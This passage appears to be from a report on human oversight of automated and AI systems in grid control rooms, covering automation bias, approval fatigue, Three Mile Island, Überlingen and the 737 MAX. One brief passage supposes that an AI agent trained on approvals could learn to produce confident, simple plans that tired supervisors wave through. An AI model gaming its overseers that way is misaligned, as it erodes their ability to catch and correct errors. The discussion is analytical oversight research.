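Choosing who loses power takes another kind of judgement. Cutting 10 MW from a shopping street may help the grid as much as cutting 10 MW from a suburb. Engineers can rank the two circuits in advance, but their ranking won't reflect that the suburb was also without power last night, or that it is −15 °C and the homes there have electric heating.

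These advantages count only if she examines the proposal before she approves it. In experiments, people often accept a machine's wrong answer.

### Agreeing with a wrong proposal

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. The formal definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, covers two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice, and omission errors when they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, as Ohio's operators did in 2003 after their alarms failed.

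The medical review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors among specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for assessing breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

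| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit of right ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how a real product would affect them.

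Wrong advice did less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography. Participants first interpreted the images alone and then saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). If these changes held at any error rate, the feedback would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than about 26% of cases, or about 42% for students.

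Forming an opinion first may have protected these participants. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order as a remedy, but the two medical experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that it works. A grid operator could follow it when the system forecasts an overload for that afternoon. But if she had only two minutes to answer, she would probably spend most of them working out her own solution.

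### Confident approval

Programmers who supervise an AI agent are closer to the position of an operator with an approval button. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. The code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a silent error, which the checks did not catch, in the other two. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

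Participants fixed the silent error in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Repairing the code presumably took some of the extra time, but they also spent a larger share of the time without typing, which would fit with careful reading. Judging control room operators by how quickly they clear requests would discourage such reading.

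An error rate this high could cancel out the benefit of asking. In the earlier example, acting at once had an expected loss of 0.5 and asking had one of about 0.32, assuming the operator wrongly approved 20% of needless actions. If she missed errors as often as the programmers missed silent ones, she would approve 61% of needless actions, and the expected loss from asking would rise to about 0.52.

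An operator who approves everything is worse than no operator. She never refuses a needed action, but she doesn't stop needless ones either, and the system still has to wait for her. If harm comes before her answer in 10% of real emergencies, the expected loss in the same example is 0.65. The human-factors chapter of NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations warns that operators' oversight can become nominal once they are in the habit of pressing "OK".

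Certified grid operators may do better than these volunteers, who were 19 to 35 and wrote programs for an experiment. The mammogram and programming experiments also don't test the strongest argument for escalation, which is that a person may know something the software doesn't. The radiologists and programmers had to find errors in the material in front of them and had no private knowledge to add. An operator who has just heard from the water company may use that information even if she is poor at spotting errors in the software's calculations.

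### Making approval harder to give

Researchers have used flight simulators to test some remedies for automation bias. According to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, making people responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions can reduce the bias. Participants told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system's output also did better than a control group. But two-person crews were just as prone to the bias as people working alone.

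The result for crews suggests that adding a second operator to confirm each approval may not be enough. Unlike two independent relays, two people who read the same recommendation on the same screen may well make the same mistake.

Clearer displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an AI agent that operates a computer. A new interface showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed. An operator who is more confident but no more accurate might be less inclined to call a colleague.

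Requiring people to work with a recommendation has shown more promise. In the second phase of the experiment in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), some participants had to interact with the figures behind an AI's suggested trajectory, while others only looked at the suggestion. The first group understood the situation more accurately and performed better, but tended to find the system less pleasant to use. The task was simple, and the researchers had designed the AI's errors so that novices could detect them.

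Software can also ask the operator to choose among several proposals instead of approving one. She can approve a single proposal without reading it, but to choose among three she has to compare them, unless she always picks the one at the top. TenneT, a transmission system operator in the Netherlands, has a tool called GridOptions that looks for overloads expected in the next 24 hours and shows several ways of switching substations to relieve them, with evidence for and against each one. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that this approach uses operators' expertise and reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the AI.

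GridOptions is one of the few AI tools that researchers have tested with working grid operators. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports on control-room sessions with all eight senior operators who used it. All eight completed a guided exercise with 11 steps, four of them without help, and they averaged 69 out of 100 on a questionnaire about trust in AI.

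The AI never offered a poor solution in these sessions, so the study does not show whether a choice of options helps operators reject bad advice. Three of the operators also used the tool freely while researchers recorded them, and these operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows exactly which switches to operate. Viebahn and colleagues attribute this to the operators already knowing the switching actions. That is plausible, but the recordings would look the same if the operators had stopped checking.

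Makers of AI agents are also moving beyond simple approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes software from LangChain, a developer of tools for AI agents, that lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each action. Editing makes particularly good use of the operator's knowledge, because she can accept a plan to cut 100 MW but substitute another circuit for the one that supplies the water company's pumps.

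### Less practice and harder cases

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation that better approval screens do not solve. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators the cases that the automation cannot handle. But operators learn to handle difficult cases partly by doing routine ones, so the automation also takes away their practice.

An operator who used to relieve 200 overloads a year by hand would be left with only two if new software handled 99% of them, and those two would be the ones the software could not resolve.

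She also knows less about the state of the grid when she has to take over. When she adjusted generators herself, she knew which lines were near their limits and what she had already tried. After hours of watching software do the work, she may have to find this out before she can decide anything. Human-factors researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. Recovering it takes time on top of the decision itself, so a deadline that suits an operator who was doing the work may be too short for one who was only supervising.

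Attention can fade quickly when automation seems to be working. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. The second result came from only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Simulator training is the obvious way to replace lost practice. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. American utilities credited regular drills for their quick load shedding in 2021, but practice carrying out orders does not teach an operator when to refuse a proposal. The exercises would have to include wrong proposals to teach that.

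There is some evidence that feedback on such mistakes helps. Between the two rounds of their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent errors, up from 10 of 36. Every participant got this feedback, so the improvement may have come partly from practice. Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

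The European research project AI4REALNET has prepared simulators for similar studies with operators of power grids, railways and air traffic, along with protocols for assessing workload and trust, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Researchers could use the simulators to measure how often operators accept a bad recommendation.

### Too many alarms and too many requests

During a grid emergency, operators get more alarms and have less time to assess them. One tripped line can set off alarms for its breakers, for low voltage nearby and for overloads on neighbouring lines. If 60 alarms arrive in ten minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to assess each one, she can assess only 30 in that time, and the most important alarm may be among the other 30.

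Operators' workload is growing in normal operation too. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) describe how operators have to handle more information, uncertainty and software applications. The researchers, who work for the French transmission operator RTE, think supervision in its present form cannot keep up.

AI advice might help an operator handle an alarm flood. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues tested this with 47 people in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant (*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, 2024). All participants had written procedures on their screens, and one of the two groups also had a box in which an AI named the cause of a developing fault and suggested a control setting. In the most demanding of the three scenarios, a cooling fault caused a flood of alarms, and the participant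 had to keep the reactor's temperature under control while a colleague dealt with the fault out in the plant.

Abbas and colleagues report that the advice reduced perceived workload and improved situation awareness. But they averaged the three scenarios when comparing the groups, so the result doesn't isolate the effect during the alarm flood. They also treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and used how far participants deviated from them as a measure of performance. The experiment therefore shows how good advice can help a busy operator, but it doesn't test whether she would notice bad advice during an alarm flood.

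Requests for approval can also overwhelm the person reviewing them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run program code, compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "Approve". Because each request uses up some of her attention, the safest policy is to send her only some of them.

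The effect is easy to see with invented numbers. Of 500 proposals, five are bad.

| Proposals sent to the reviewer | Bad ones among them | Share of these she catches | Bad ones that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 5 | 40% | 3.0 |
| The 50 that look riskiest | 4 | 90% | 1.4 |
| The 5 that look riskiest | 2 | 95% | 3.1 |

The middle policy is best here only because the software ranks four of the five bad proposals among the 50 riskiest. If it ranked only one of them there, 4.1 bad proposals would go ahead, and sending every proposal for human review would be safer. The benefit of sending fewer requests therefore depends on how well the software ranks risk, and software that fails to detect its own mistakes will rank them as routine.

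The AI industry has largely accepted the principle. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, and Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a central weakness. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately. An intruder in a grid's control software could try the same by hiding one harmful switching command among hundreds of harmless requests.

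Reducing the number of requests also makes Bainbridge's problem worse. An operator who sees only the 50 riskiest proposals is more alert but no longer sees ordinary ones. She would need more simulator practice to make up for that lost exposure.

Software could also show a confidence level for each proposal, so that the operator knows which ones to check more carefully. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed assistant for grid operators that would alert them in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low. This would help only if the confidence levels were accurate, so that about nine in ten proposals marked "90% certain" proved correct. Engineers can check this for everyday congestion because there are many cases, but there are too few to check it well for rare emergencies, when the operator would most need it.

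### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extend it. They argue that someone has to judge an agent's actions as it works, because nobody can test every sequence of steps it might take. That person is usually also the agent's user, with her own job to finish, and the agent produces plans and explanations faster than she can read them. She starts to approve without looking closely, and over time she loses the skills she would need to recognise an error.

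They add that the agent may change too. If developers count approvals as successes during training, the agent can learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that a tired supervisor will readily accept.

Mitchell and colleagues did no experiments, and the evidence they cite is uneven. They cite good evidence for automation bias, as well as research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. For a lasting loss of skill, they rely partly on self-reports and on early findings about brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. They present the training loop as a possibility. On a grid, it would arise only if a supplier trained its system on operators' approvals.

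They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. The programming experiment gives neither side much support. People who often used AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent errors than people who seldom did, so there was no sign that users had adapted or that their skills had eroded. With 36 participants and no measurements over months or years, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

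Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers give supervisors breaks, rotate them between tasks, and end productivity targets that penalise careful review. They also suggest planting known errors among an agent's proposals to see whether the supervisor catches them. In a control room, this would measure how often an operator approves an action she should refuse, which the NRC's and HSE's figures do not measure. The test would need many trials, because a short run of successes proves little. The software would have to block any planted proposal she approved, and each planted proposal would add to the requests she has to read. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to rate their staff.

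## When an operator and an automatic system disagree, which should prevail?

If an automatic system needs an operator's approval to act, she can refuse before anything happens. The decision is harder if the system has already acted and she believes it is wrong, or if its instruction contradicts one from another person. In some nuclear power and aviation accidents, people overrode automation that was right, and in others automation overrode correct actions by people.

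### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened to reduce high pressure and then failed to close. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a light in the control room showed whether the valve had power, not whether it was open. When the light indicated that the power holding the valve open had gone off, the operators assumed that the valve had shut, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

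According to the magazine Physics Today, low pressure in the reactor automatically started the emergency pumps about two minutes after the turbine shut down. The pumps injected 1,000 gallons of water a minute, and the operators cut this to less than 100.

The operators acted as they did because they had been trained to hold a specified water level in the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam above the water controls the reactor's pressure. The level was high, and they feared the tank would fill completely. But the reactor was losing water through the open valve, and the control room had no gauge that directly showed how much water covered the core.

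About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. At full flow the pumps would have supplied about three times as much water as was being lost, but the operators had reduced the flow to less than a third of the loss. Much of the core was out of the water for long periods and was severely damaged. The President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

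Other investigators called operator error the fundamental cause. The President's Commission agreed that leaving the pumps on would have made the accident insignificant, but looked for the fundamental causes in what had confused the operators. The misleading valve light was one source of confusion. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had also focused mostly on large breaks in the cooling system, whereas this accident involved a small one.

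Operators eventually have to reduce the flow from the emergency pumps, so a total ban on doing so would not have worked. In April 1979 the NRC told owners of similar reactors to leave emergency injection running until the coolant was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point, or until other pumps had taken over. Operators could still override the automatic system, but only after readings closely tied to the danger showed that the core was safe.

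### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without ground equipment. TCAS first warns a crew of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

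The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet when the sequence began.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
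| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS issued them an advisory to climb. One of the pilots pointed this out, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

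The controller was working alone at two screens while also handling a third aircraft. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone lines. He could not see the TCAS advisories, and he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

TCAS had better data than the controller. According to a safety notice quoted by FlightGlobal, a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should make the final decision, but found that a pilot has no better basis for that decision than what TCAS can provide.

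Better data is only part of the argument. The collision happened because each crew followed a different authority. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the two would have passed more than 1,000 feet apart. The controller's late instruction could therefore have worked if nobody had followed TCAS. There would also have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS, according to a passage from the BFU report that the aviation company MiGFlug quotes. Once the Tupolev's crew had gone against their TCAS advisory, the system made matters worse by requiring the Boeing to descend faster, which reduced the height difference between the two aircraft.

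### How the rule became clear

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule on whether to follow the controller or TCAS. Their flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide for pilots called the system a backup to air traffic control. But in 1997 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had sent governments training guidance that told pilots to follow the TCAS advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instructions. ICAO (2002) quoted this guidance in another letter to governments the month after the collision.

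By then ICAO also had a report on a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 that injured passengers and crew. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), in both cases a controller had contradicted an advisory and a crew had manoeuvred against it. The amended procedure, reproduced in ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, took effect in 2003. It requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS.

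The procedure lets a pilot decline an advisory to climb if climbing would be dangerous, but it never allows a pilot to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory, because the other crew may be manoeuvring that way. Controllers may not try to change an aircraft's flight path once its pilot has reported an advisory.

ICAO also kept an older sentence that lets pilots use their "best judgement and full authority" to avoid a collision. The BFU had criticised that wording for giving pilots a freedom that does not fit how TCAS works. That freedom can be compatible with TCAS if pilots use their own judgement only in cases nobody foresaw, but a crew with half a minute left may not read the wording that way.

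Pilots do not reliably follow TCAS advisories, even though the rule is clear. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses a year of radar data from busy European airspace to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Drozdowski and Michalski's article on the study, *What's Going On Up There?*, reports that pilots followed only 38% of advisories and ignored or flew against 58%. Compliance was markedly higher when measured 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly.

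The 38% figure probably makes pilots look worse than they were. A pilot has five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent, so a crew that responds correctly can narrowly fail an eight-second test. The timing does not explain why some crews went the wrong way, and the study did not examine the reason. FlightGlobal reports that such reactions reached 22% for advisories to climb or descend. Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly the advisory correctly, so the response depends less on the pilot's reaction.

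### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, the automation had worse information than the pilots. A function called MCAS was designed to lower the nose during manual flight when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

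MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and in both accidents that sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS responded by moving the stabilizer to lower the nose. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's summary of its review, reports that a pilot could counter this with an electric switch, but that MCAS reset when the pilot released the switch and lowered the nose again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its position. If each command moved it two units and the pilot reversed only one, the stabilizer would be four units from where it started after four rounds. Eventually the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

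Pilots could stop this by switching off the motor that moved the stabilizer. After the first crash, the FAA's emergency directive of 7 November 2018 required crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The second aircraft crashed four months later. In both accidents the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings and false indications, and the crews could not manage these and the moving stabilizer at the same time.

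The FAA had described the directive as an interim measure. Its later review set a stricter requirement, that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing changed the design in several ways:

- MCAS compares both sensors, and a single false reading no longer activates it.
- It acts once for each high-angle event, and cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value.
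- It stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose.
- A message that the sensors disagree appears on every aircraft. Previously it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.
- A separate monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down false stabilizer commands.

Crews also received new procedures and training. Boeing's *737 Updates* adds that pilots can override MCAS at any time, though in principle they could before the crashes too. Most importantly, a pilot who is slow to recognise the fault can now still keep control with the column alone.

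### Limits that yield and limits that do not

Aircraft makers have also disagreed about whether a pilot should be able to exceed a limit deliberately. On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, the flight computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, the controls push back when the bank passes about 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies enough force can bank further.

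A hard limit is easiest to justify for stalls. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back, and the computers hold the aircraft close to the steepest angle the wing can sustain. A steeper angle wouldn't help, because the wing would lose lift. The limit on structural load is harder to defend. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. A pilot about to hit a mountain might reasonably accept structural damage to avoid it, but a hard limit prevents her from using that margin.

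Hard limits also depend on sensors. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at about the same value as the aircraft climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was right, and lowered the nose. The crew stopped the descent after losing about 4,000 feet, and later disabled the protection by switching off equipment that supplied the false data. Operators therefore need a way to disable a hard limit even when the system votes among sensors, but it should be slower and more deliberate than pulling harder on the stick.

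At nuclear plants, operators have more freedom to start a reactor shutdown than to prevent or interrupt one. They can trip the reactor by hand whenever they see a reason, which inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction, and the protection system can trip it without them. Under IEEE 603, an American standard for nuclear safety systems, a protective action must run to completion once it has begun, and the operator must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. Some trips can be bypassed during start-up, but the protection system must prevent the bypass when conditions no longer permit it.

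This arrangement suits a reactor trip because shutting down is nearly always the safer choice. If the trip was needless, the owner loses electricity sales and the grid loses a large generator, but operators can restart the reactor. The arrangement suits emergency cooling less well because operators have to adjust the cooling for hours afterwards.

### When each side should prevail

The table compares the cases on three points that bear on precedence.

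| Case | Who had better information? | Could the action be undone? | Did the person know what the automation was doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The automatic system, which responded to low pressure | Yes, operators could reduce the flow later | They knew it was injecting water, but not why the reactor needed it |
| Überlingen | TCAS | Yes, a crew can return to its old height | The Tupolev's crew knew their own advisory but did not allow for the Boeing's; the controller knew of neither |
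| 737 MAX | The pilots, who had other instruments | At first, but less so with each repetition | Not reliably, amid several warnings |
| Flight limits | Usually the computers, unless sensors fail | Usually, if there is enough height | Usually, but not when false data activates the limit |
| Reactor trip | Either | Yes, by restarting | Yes |

The information an operator has should count for more than her rank or experience. The operators at Three Mile Island were trained, but they judged the water in the core from the level in another tank. An operator has good reason to override an automatic system when she has a separate measurement that contradicts the system's. General distrust of the system is a much weaker reason, even though people more often err by accepting its output than by rejecting it.

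The second consideration is what remains repairable if the wrong side prevails. Too much cooling water would have been a nuisance, whereas too little destroyed the core. Such a difference favours the automatic action even when the operator is more likely than not to be right. Let M again be the cost of a missed action and F that of a false one. An operator who believes with probability q that the action is needless should block it only if

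q × F > (1 − q) × M.

If M is 100 times F, she has to be more than 99% sure. If they are equal, 50% is enough.

An action that repeats or accumulates changes this calculation, because F grows each time. Pilots could recover from a single nose-down command from MCAS, but not from a series of them. Automation that can override a person should therefore have a limit on its total effect. Without one, the person needs a simple way to stop it that works even before she understands the fault.

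When operators' actions affect one another, they also need to follow the same rule about whether the operator or the system prevails. A pilot may have a good reason to distrust a TCAS advisory, but the crew of the other aircraft cannot know that. In such cases a uniform rule can be safer than letting two well-informed people each decide for themselves, although the rule still needs exceptions for dangers such as hitting the ground.

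A right to override is of little use if the operator does not know that the automation is acting. The FAA's first directive on the 737 MAX relied on pilots recognising the problem in time, but its final requirements largely removed that reliance.

### Blocking a load-shedding relay

Suppose an operator in Texas notices that the frequency reading from one substation keeps dipping to 59.5 Hz while the rest of the grid is at 60.0 Hz. A relay there will cut power to a district if the reading falls to 59.3 Hz. She believes the reading is wrong and wants to block the relay.

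The operator has time to have someone check a second meter in the same substation, because the rest of the grid is healthy. If that meter shows 60.0 Hz, she has independent evidence that the relay is faulty, and she should be able to block it until a technician repairs it. Blocking it removes little protection. If 100 equal relays together shed 5% of load in the first stage, the other 99 will still shed 4.95%. If the second meter also dips to 59.5 Hz, the substation may be in a part of the grid that has separated from the rest, and the relay should stay in service.

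Now suppose that the main frequency display in her control room drops to 59.4 Hz. She hasn't heard of any power station failing, so she suspects the display and wants to block the whole first stage before it cuts off customers across the state. But each relay measures frequency in its own substation and doesn't use her display, so her doubt about the display is no reason to block the relays. If the display is wrong, they will measure normal frequency and do nothing anyway, and if it is right, blocking them could contribute to a blackout.

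An operator would have reason to block a whole stage of load shedding during a fall in frequency only if the relays shared a fault, such as a wrong setting copied into all of them. She would need to be very sure of the fault, because shedding the first stage unnecessarily would cut off 5% of load for perhaps an hour or two, while a blackout could last for days. Other companies also set their relays to shed a share of load on the assumption that hers will do the same. The relays should therefore prevail if she wants to block the whole stage. The record of pilots with TCAS suggests that a written instruction alone would not be enough to prevent her from blocking it. It would be safer to let her block one relay but give her no command that blocks the stage.

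If the faulty relay has already cut off the district, the operator can ask for permission to restore the connection. The relay should then stay out of service, or act only when a second measurement agrees with the first. Otherwise the same false reading could disconnect the district again minutes later, much as MCAS lowered the plane's nose again each time the pilot released the trim switch.

An operator may also be right that load shedding is harmful even when the frequency reading is correct. Shedding was probably harmful in this way in Spain and Portugal in 2025, but the grid collapsed about five seconds after it began, too soon for anyone to diagnose the problem and block the relays. To prevent such shedding, engineers would have to build a voltage condition into the relays beforehand.

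## What changes when the automated system is a learned model or an AI agent?

Unlike a relay, a learned controller or an AI agent has no fixed setting that determines when it acts. Grid companies have begun to use several kinds of learned models, but so far mostly to inform human decisions.

### AI in control rooms in 2026

Forecasting is the most established use. Models trained on past weather and demand predict how much power customers will use and how much wind and solar plants will produce. A poor forecast can leave too few power stations running, but operators can see the error grow as meter readings come in. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as decision support, giving operators recommendations so they can decide faster.

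Language models are also being tried in planned maintenance. Owners of power lines and power stations ask the system operator for permission to take equipment out of service, and the operator's staff check that the grid can do without it. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, describes in its *2025 Year in Review* a pilot project that uses language models to help manage these requests. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the software divides the work among several agents, and the developers test each one separately before combining them. One agent extracts keywords from outage reports, which CAISO's engineers have been reading themselves.

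The software company OATI makes the product, and its *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* advertises "real deployment experience" from a 2026 panel that included CAISO. However, CAISO's own review calls the project a pilot.

In EPRI's aLLarMa demonstration (2026), a language model summarizes alarms for control-room staff. EPRI describes the online version as early-stage, and it covers a single substation.

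In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious assistant. One of their reasons is that an operator may need to find a single passage in the rules within minutes, and NERC's reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages. The assistant would look up procedures, suggest an action and test it on a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real grid. The operator would then decide, because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. In the only case study, a language model matched equipment names in the real-time control software with those in the planning software. This could save engineers time, but it does not show that the assistant would give good advice in an emergency.

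*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes work at RTE, the French transmission operator, on software that lets an AI agent run grid simulations. In preliminary tests, some of them on models of RTE's real grid, an agent loaded a network, simulated the loss of single pieces of equipment and retrieved the results. Picault and Goubet have not yet published success rates. They want experts to validate critical actions and would limit each user's tools so that operations staff could not change the network's structure through an agent.

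None of these tools opens a breaker by itself. Public evidence of a learned controller that switches transmission equipment without approval is hard to find, though a company could use one without publishing anything about it.

Security rules also affect which language models a control room can use. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide presentation from NLR, the US national laboratory that developed eGridGPT, states that NERC's security standards do not currently allow cloud services. The laboratory therefore wants models small enough to run on a company's own computers, or even on a laptop. The most capable commercial models usually run in their developers' data centres, so control rooms may have to use weaker ones.

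### No setting to look up

An engineer can tell when a load-shedding relay in Texas will trip by reading its frequency setting and time delay. A neural network has no equivalent settings. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, trained several networks to relieve overloads and low voltage. One has five layers of 128 units, with about 65,000 adjustable numbers between those layers alone. Anyone with access can print these numbers out, but can't tell from any small group of them when the controller will act.

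Researchers find out what a learned controller does mainly by running it, and the results may not hold for another controller with the same design and training data. By contrast, two relays of the same model with the same setting should trip at the same frequency. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) reports on 11 designs, each trained five times from different random starting points. For one design, only three of the five runs succeeded.

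### Conditions absent from training

Engineers can work out from a relay's setting how it will respond, even in a situation they did not foresee, but a learned controller's response may not be known until it happens.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a learned controller on a small simulated grid. Under normal conditions and without any safety check, the controller kept the grid running for an average of 164 of 200 possible steps. When Malik forced a line out of service, the grid failed within 50 steps on average. The outage test had only 20 runs, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is.

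Less drastic changes may do less harm. Hoppe and colleagues simulated a year of future operation, in 15-minute intervals, using the layout of a real neighbourhood grid in northern Germany. Their controller could reduce solar output, car charging and heat-pump use at a tenth of the connection points. With correct grid data, it reduced the total size of the voltage and overload violations by 98.9%, and measurement noise hardly affected this. Errors in the line data, typically around 5%, had a larger effect, but the controller still removed most of the violations.

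Hoppe and colleagues left out every case in which voltage was more than 20% above or below normal, because protection systems would usually deal with those. This division of work is sensible, but the controller never trained on the most extreme conditions, and the results don't show what it would do if the protection failed to act.

Some learned controllers do cope with events that were not in their training. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) describes a controller that steadies generators after a short circuit. The researchers simulated eight faults and kept three of them out of the training. In one plotted example, the controller steadied the generators after one of these three faults. A simpler controller with a fixed formula failed in every trial. But the three faults were of the same general type as the training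 faults and occurred on the same simulated grid, so the test shows only that the controller could handle a new case of a known problem.

### Confidence without experience

A learned controller can attach a confidence level to its choice, but the figure may be wrong just when the operator needs it. Malik's controller, like many others, gives each possible action a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

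probability of an action = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all actions.

If three actions have scores of 5, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 98%, 2% and 1%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, apart from rounding, even if all three actions would make matters worse. The 98% means only that one score is well above the others. Training tends to produce useful scores for situations like those in the training data, but it does not ensure that the scores will be closer together in unfamiliar situations.

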